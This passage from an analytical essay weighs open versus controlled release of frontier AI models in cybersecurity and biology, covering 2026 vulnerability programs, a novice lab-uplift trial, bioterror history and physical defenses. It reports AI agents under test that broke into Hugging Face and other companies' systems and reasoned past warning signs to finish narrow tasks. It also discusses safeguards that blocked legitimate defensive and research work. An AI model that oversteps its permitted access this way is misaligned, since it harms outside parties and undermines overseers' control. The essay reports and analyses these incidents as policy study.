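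But high overlap also weakens the pluralist case, because the hundredth defender finds very little that the first 99 missed and mostly sends maintainers duplicate reports. When overlap is low, each new defender finds something new, but attackers can still use most of the vulnerabilities they hold.

Depleting an attacker's stock of flaws also requires maintainers to patch them and users to install the patches. Suppose defenders find 80 percent of the flaws an attacker could use, maintainers have patched 12 percent of those, and a third of users have installed the patches. The attacker has then lost only about 3 percent of its openings.

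### The defender-first programs of 2026

Project Glasswing began on April 7 with twelve large technology companies and had about 50 partners by late May. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that it then added roughly 150 organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others rely on, which is sensible if one repair can protect millions of users.

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, based on a survey of only some partners. Of these and the 5,500 verified flaws from open-source scanning, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical.

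It is much harder to tell how many of those the partners have repaired. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, so companies evidently repaired a lot. But Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws in the first progress report had patches and that Anthropic wanted people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic argued that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Its ledger partly addresses the problem of checking, because it contains a coded fingerprint of each finding that outsiders can compare with the details once they are published.

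In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the program had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company has been moving money and staff toward repair. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it promised to shift support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the fixes. In August it put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, including patching (TNW, 2026). OpenAI runs a similar program, Daybreak, with a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber (The Hacker News, 2026). As of May, neither company had released its strongest hacking model to the public.

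In July, the White House announced its own effort, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. It was set up with open-source groups and companies that run critical infrastructure. A clearinghouse could in principle merge duplicate reports and tell maintainers which repairs are urgent, which extra holders can't do. But at the end of July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no official guidance on how companies could take part, how the government would protect what they submitted or how it would set priorities.

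Meanwhile, the advantage was running out. Within about a month of Glasswing's launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of the simulated networks that Mythos Preview had completed. GLM-5.3, an open model with comparable skills, came out in August, about four months after the launch. Garrity reports that on September 8, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 open-source patches and more than 26,000 candidate flaws. In Commey's terms, a substitute arrived before protection did for most of these flaws. The partners' own products did better, though it is unclear by how much.

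This record suggests that a defender-first window is not enough on its own, but it is a weak argument for publishing the model in April. Publishing then would have given thousands more people the means to find flaws when maintainers were already asking for fewer reports, and it would have given attackers the model four months sooner. A stronger argument for wider access is that Anthropic has about 200 partner organizations, and companies outside the program that had good engineers and their own code to repair also went without the model for those four months.

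### The Hugging Face break-in

In the clearest case of a defender benefiting from its own copy of a model, a frontier developer caused the attack. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models and datasets. In July 2026, an AI system got into part of the company's internal network and moved through it over a weekend, taking many thousands of actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and its software packages were clean. Its monitoring, which uses language models to separate real alarms from noise, had detected the break-in. Staff removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and called in outside specialists and the police.

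Hugging Face staff had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had touched. They first gave it to leading models through the developers' commercial services. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released the month before, on its own computers. The model finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to be sent outside the company.

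At that point Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said the model was one of its own, running in an internal test with reduced safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI gave a fuller account in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool had warned the company on June 27 about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the AI agents under test, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into an account on another service.

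Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". He was not neutral, since his company signed the July letter in favor of open models about a week after its disclosure. But the refusals are a real problem. Commey listed how often safeguards block legitimate defense among the things nobody has measured, and these refusals are one well-documented case, which occurred when the work was urgent.

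Controlled access might have solved part of the problem. By May, Anthropic was letting vetted security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions, and the expanded version of the program lists incident response among the uses for its basic tier, Defense Access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's publicly available models block most cyber work. In a test on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for Defense Access and none for the next tier up, which is meant for teams that also carry out authorized attacks. A real investigator might fare better, since those were attack tasks, but a filter could also block a log full of attack commands because it resembles them. An organization would also have to get approval before the emergency, and it would still be sending its stolen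 passwords to another company.

Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready on one's own servers before an incident, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The case is weaker support for publishing *frontier* weights than it may seem, because GLM-5.2 was good enough to read a log even though it was about four months behind the best closed models in hacking. Hugging Face also has AI engineers and powerful computers available, which most victims don't.

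The victim used GLM-5.2 only after the damage, to find out how far it went. A faster answer helps a victim decide which passwords to replace and whom to warn. Detection also worked only after the intruder had reached several internal systems. The extra copy of the model therefore reduced the harm from an attack already under way, but did not make the attack less likely.

The attacker was neither a criminal who had downloaded a model nor a thief. OpenAI is one of the three companies at the frontier and has far more security staff than most possible holders, so limiting weights to a few careful holders would not have prevented this incident.

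### Other break-ins during tests

On July 30, Anthropic also reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. In August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during an AISI test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and the models themselves, which reasoned their way past warning signs and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

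CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar accident in August. In September, the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026) reported break-ins by Google's model. Within about three months, four large American developers had each acknowledged at least one break-in by a model they were testing.

None of these accidents came close to catastrophe, but they show that the risk from each holder isn't negligible, even among companies with large safety teams. If each holder had two such accidents a year and one accident in 1,000 turned into a disaster, four holders would together have a 0.8 percent chance of a disaster each year, and forty would have a 7.7 percent chance. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and accidents at holders with weaker models might do less damage.

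Other holders might also be less careful than these developers, who were testing for dangerous abilities, had people watching and eventually told the public. Anyone who downloads a capable open model can switch off its safeguards and connect it to the internet, with no monitoring team to notice a break-in and no duty to report one.

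## Biology: trials, response times and the record of attacks

Biology is the hardest case for the argument that defenders are safe if they have the same model as attackers. A software company can copy a patch to millions of computers in seconds, but protecting millions of people with a vaccine requires designing it, testing it on volunteers, manufacturing it and injecting each person.

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried about "a strong attacker-defender asymmetry" in biology. A sufficiently capable model might let an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defense would take several years even in the best case. He cited as evidence Operation Warp Speed, the US government program that paid for developing and manufacturing COVID-19 vaccines.

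### How long a vaccine takes

Scientists in China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. The American company Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer got an injection on March 16, and regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18. Of the 342 days from genome to authorization, preparation for the first injection took 63, and trials and review took 277. Design took the other two days, so an AI that could design a vaccine instantly would have saved only those two.

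AI might also shorten the paperwork and help factories run better. But researchers running a trial still have to wait for volunteers to develop immunity, and then for enough of the unprotected ones to catch the disease.

"Several years" is too long for the first authorized vaccine, which took less than one, but about right for protecting most of the world. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated by late May 2021, about 500 days after the genome was published. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Warp Speed also had a head start, because researchers had been studying related viruses for years.

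The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. This would require preparing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping trial sites and factories on standby, which mostly takes money. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes, are fast to adapt.

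Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. Infections grow about 20,000-fold in that time if they double every week, and about 140-fold if they double every two weeks. Measures that slow the spread in the first months may therefore matter as much as the vaccine.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Attackers may also know how a laboratory procedure works but be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

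For eight weeks the participants worked with low-risk materials and no human guidance on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so participants with AI were more like someone who holds the weights than like an ordinary customer.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

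| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants, although the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). That difference was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session, of whom 80 percent succeeded with AI and 63 percent without. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, more of the AI group than of the group without AI completed 21 of them.

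Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes the possibility that AI makes success less likely. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it's weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The trial is better at ruling out a very large effect than a moderate one. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few participants completed them that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

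Participants may also have used the models badly, and more patient or better trained users might have got more out of them. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The models also often gave wrong answers about which materials to use.

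In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and never had to combine the steps into one project.

The result is reassuring about what a novice could do with mid-2025 models, but it doesn't measure how many people would try. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and also led three times as many people to try, there would be 4.2 times as many successes. Open release could affect both the chance of success and the number of people who try.

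### Skilled users and stronger models

AI helps novices much more at a computer than at a laboratory bench. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review this evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and conclude that AI does help, but still mostly with digital work. According to a later analysis they cite, the laboratory trial understates the danger because hands-on knowledge is a smaller barrier than people suppose.

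The barrier may shrink as machines do more of the physical lab work. Chan and colleagues describe laboratory robots that have correctly carried out instructions written by language models, but they have found no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and laboratory tests confirmed that it works.

Trained scientists may benefit before novices do, because they can ask better questions and recognize a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. The experiment had a legitimate purpose and is weak evidence about weapons, but it shows that a 2025 model could improve physical laboratory work.

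Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic treats several of its 2026 models as having reached the lower threshold, partly out of caution. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it said that whether the model reached the higher threshold was much less clear than before. It decided that the model did not, but that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

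In its September assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. It produced few new ideas, presented guesses as figures, and overstated what its plans could achieve. People who didn't know the subject carried forward errors that people who knew it tended to catch.

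Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise, in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model. This is good evidence that AI can spread scarce expertise, which would help both defenders and attackers. But the teams only had to write a plan, not breed or plant a resistant crop.

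*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the results for the version released in November. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model hadn't reached the higher threshold, but doubted that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump before it happened.

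A developer made these judgments about its own closed models, using small panels of experts. In hacking, an open model matched Mythos 5 about five months after Mythos 5 came out. If biology follows the same schedule, anyone with enough hardware may already be able to download a model that could help a well-funded group. Skill at hacking doesn't guarantee equal skill at biology, so somebody needs to test each model's biology skills directly before its release.

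Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is only a partial remedy. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers then retrained it on such data and restored a modest part of the missing ability. In one survey, 61.5 percent of the most advanced specialized tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The availability of such tools weakens the case for withholding an equivalent model, but a general model that explains how to use them could still add a good deal of risk.

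### The record of attacks

Biological terrorism has been rare and mostly unsuccessful. Members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984 by contaminating restaurant food, and nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed and it turned to nerve gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory sent them without help.

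Alexander finds this record reassuring. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he notes that the median death toll for the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list is zero, and that the list leaves out people caught before they could release anything. Most of the classic agents don't spread from person to person, which limits the damage. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a mailing that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects governments to panic and impose controls at that point.

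However, a median of zero is weak evidence about the worst attack. Even 40 attacks without a catastrophe would be compatible with a 7 percent chance of catastrophe in each. And nearly all past attackers worked without AI.

Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase in effectiveness. Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine more doublings. With one attempt every two years on average, the chance of at least one warning attack in that interval is 89 percent if effectiveness doubles every six months, which makes the interval four and a half years. If it doubles every month, the interval is nine months and the chance is 31 percent.

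He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. With two attempts a year, the chance of a warning within the nine months goes back up to 78 percent. But an attempt gives a warning only if investigators recognize that the attacker used AI. If they recognize half of the attempts, the chance is 53 percent. Recognition is harder when the attacker runs a downloaded model, because the developer has no record of its use.

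His argument also assumes that attacks become more effective gradually. The anthrax letters could harm only people who came into contact with the spores, while a contagious disease can reach people the attacker never came near. An attacker who switches from anthrax to a contagious disease skips the intermediate stages. Alexander's other fallback is that damage from AI hacking will alarm governments anyway. That may well happen, but controls designed after a wave of hacking might not cover biology.

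Controls imposed after a small attack can prevent the release of new open models but can't recall those already in circulation. The bet therefore works only if none of those models can do much more harm than that attack did. Users often keep finding ways to get more capability from a model for months after its release.

Test results may also come too late. A co-author of the novice trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if the results are bad. He says this works only when a release is at least partly reversible. The novice trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Open models trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so by the time the results of a closed-model trial are published, an equivalent open model may already be available.

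### Defenses that don't depend on the disease

Filters, germicidal lamps and masks work against many airborne diseases, including new ones, and people can install or stockpile them before an attack. They are the best evidence from biology for d/acc, Buterin's program of speeding up defensive technology.

In a room with well-mixed air, the concentration of germs is inversely proportional to how fast ventilation, filters and lamps remove or kill them. Raising the rate from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration by two thirds. In a room-sized test chamber at the University of Leeds that already had three air changes an hour, far-ultraviolet lamps added the equivalent of 184 more, cutting the level of live airborne bacteria by about 98 percent.

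Results in occupied buildings have been weaker. In a trial reported in 2025, germicidal lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes didn't significantly reduce respiratory infections in the main analysis, though a second analysis suggested a drop of about 12 percent. The lamps weren't the far-ultraviolet type, and residents could still infect each other in their bedrooms. A city would have to treat a large share of its indoor air to slow an epidemic much.

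Masks cost less and people can carry them. An N95 mask stops at least 95 percent of the particles in a standard test, but it can't filter air that leaks in around the edges. If a tenth of each breath leaks in, the wearer inhales 14.5 percent of the particles instead of 5. Protecting nurses, power workers and food suppliers well therefore depends on stockpiling masks and fitting them properly.

Early detection also gives responders more time. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak three weeks sooner means finding it at an eighth of the size. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was already sampling wastewater from arriving aircraft. AI can help identify an unfamiliar organism in these samples, but people still have to collect them at enough sites and sequence them.

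Screening DNA orders could stop an attack before it starts. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a computer design into a physical molecule. Screening software mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so it can miss unfamiliar designs produced by AI. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that such software had missed many redesigned toxins. They had privately told the suppliers before publishing, and an updated version of the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

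Defenders had time to act first in this case and largely succeeded, probably because only a few suppliers had to change their software. Incomplete coverage is the larger gap in screening. The federal screening standard applied only to buyers with federal research money, and President Trump ordered a revision of it in May 2025. Small machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory also make screening harder to enforce.

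### What more holders of the weights would add

Air filters, masks and wastewater sampling need factories, money and staff, which a hospital doesn't get by downloading a frontier model. Vaccine makers and screening companies do need good AI, but they are few and easy to identify, so a developer can give them controlled access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organizations to apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions than Fable, the public version of the same model.

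Controlled access hinders legitimate researchers. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut by about 85 percent the number of times a biology question sent the user to a weaker model, so the earlier filter had evidently caught many harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that virology and toxicology, which a vaccine researcher may well need, stayed blocked.

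Anthropic's systems also refused a request for help with a grant application for research intended to make a virus more dangerous, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The company couldn't determine whether the research it had blocked in such cases was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026), so some of the people it refused may have been honest scientists.

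The best argument for more holders in biology is that some laboratories can't rely on an American company. A public health institute in a country under sanctions, for example, might lose access in the middle of an outbreak. But perhaps a few hundred institutes are in this position. A developer could license them individually, and an older or more specialized model might be enough for most of their work.

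The argument from substitutes is also weaker here than in software, because releasing the weights does little to speed up vaccine trials or get masks fitted. Governments can buy physical defenses without adding holders, and these defenses lower p, the risk from each holder in the earlier sum, whoever has the weights. If they halved the chance that an attack became a catastrophe, the world could have twice as many holders with the same biological risk.
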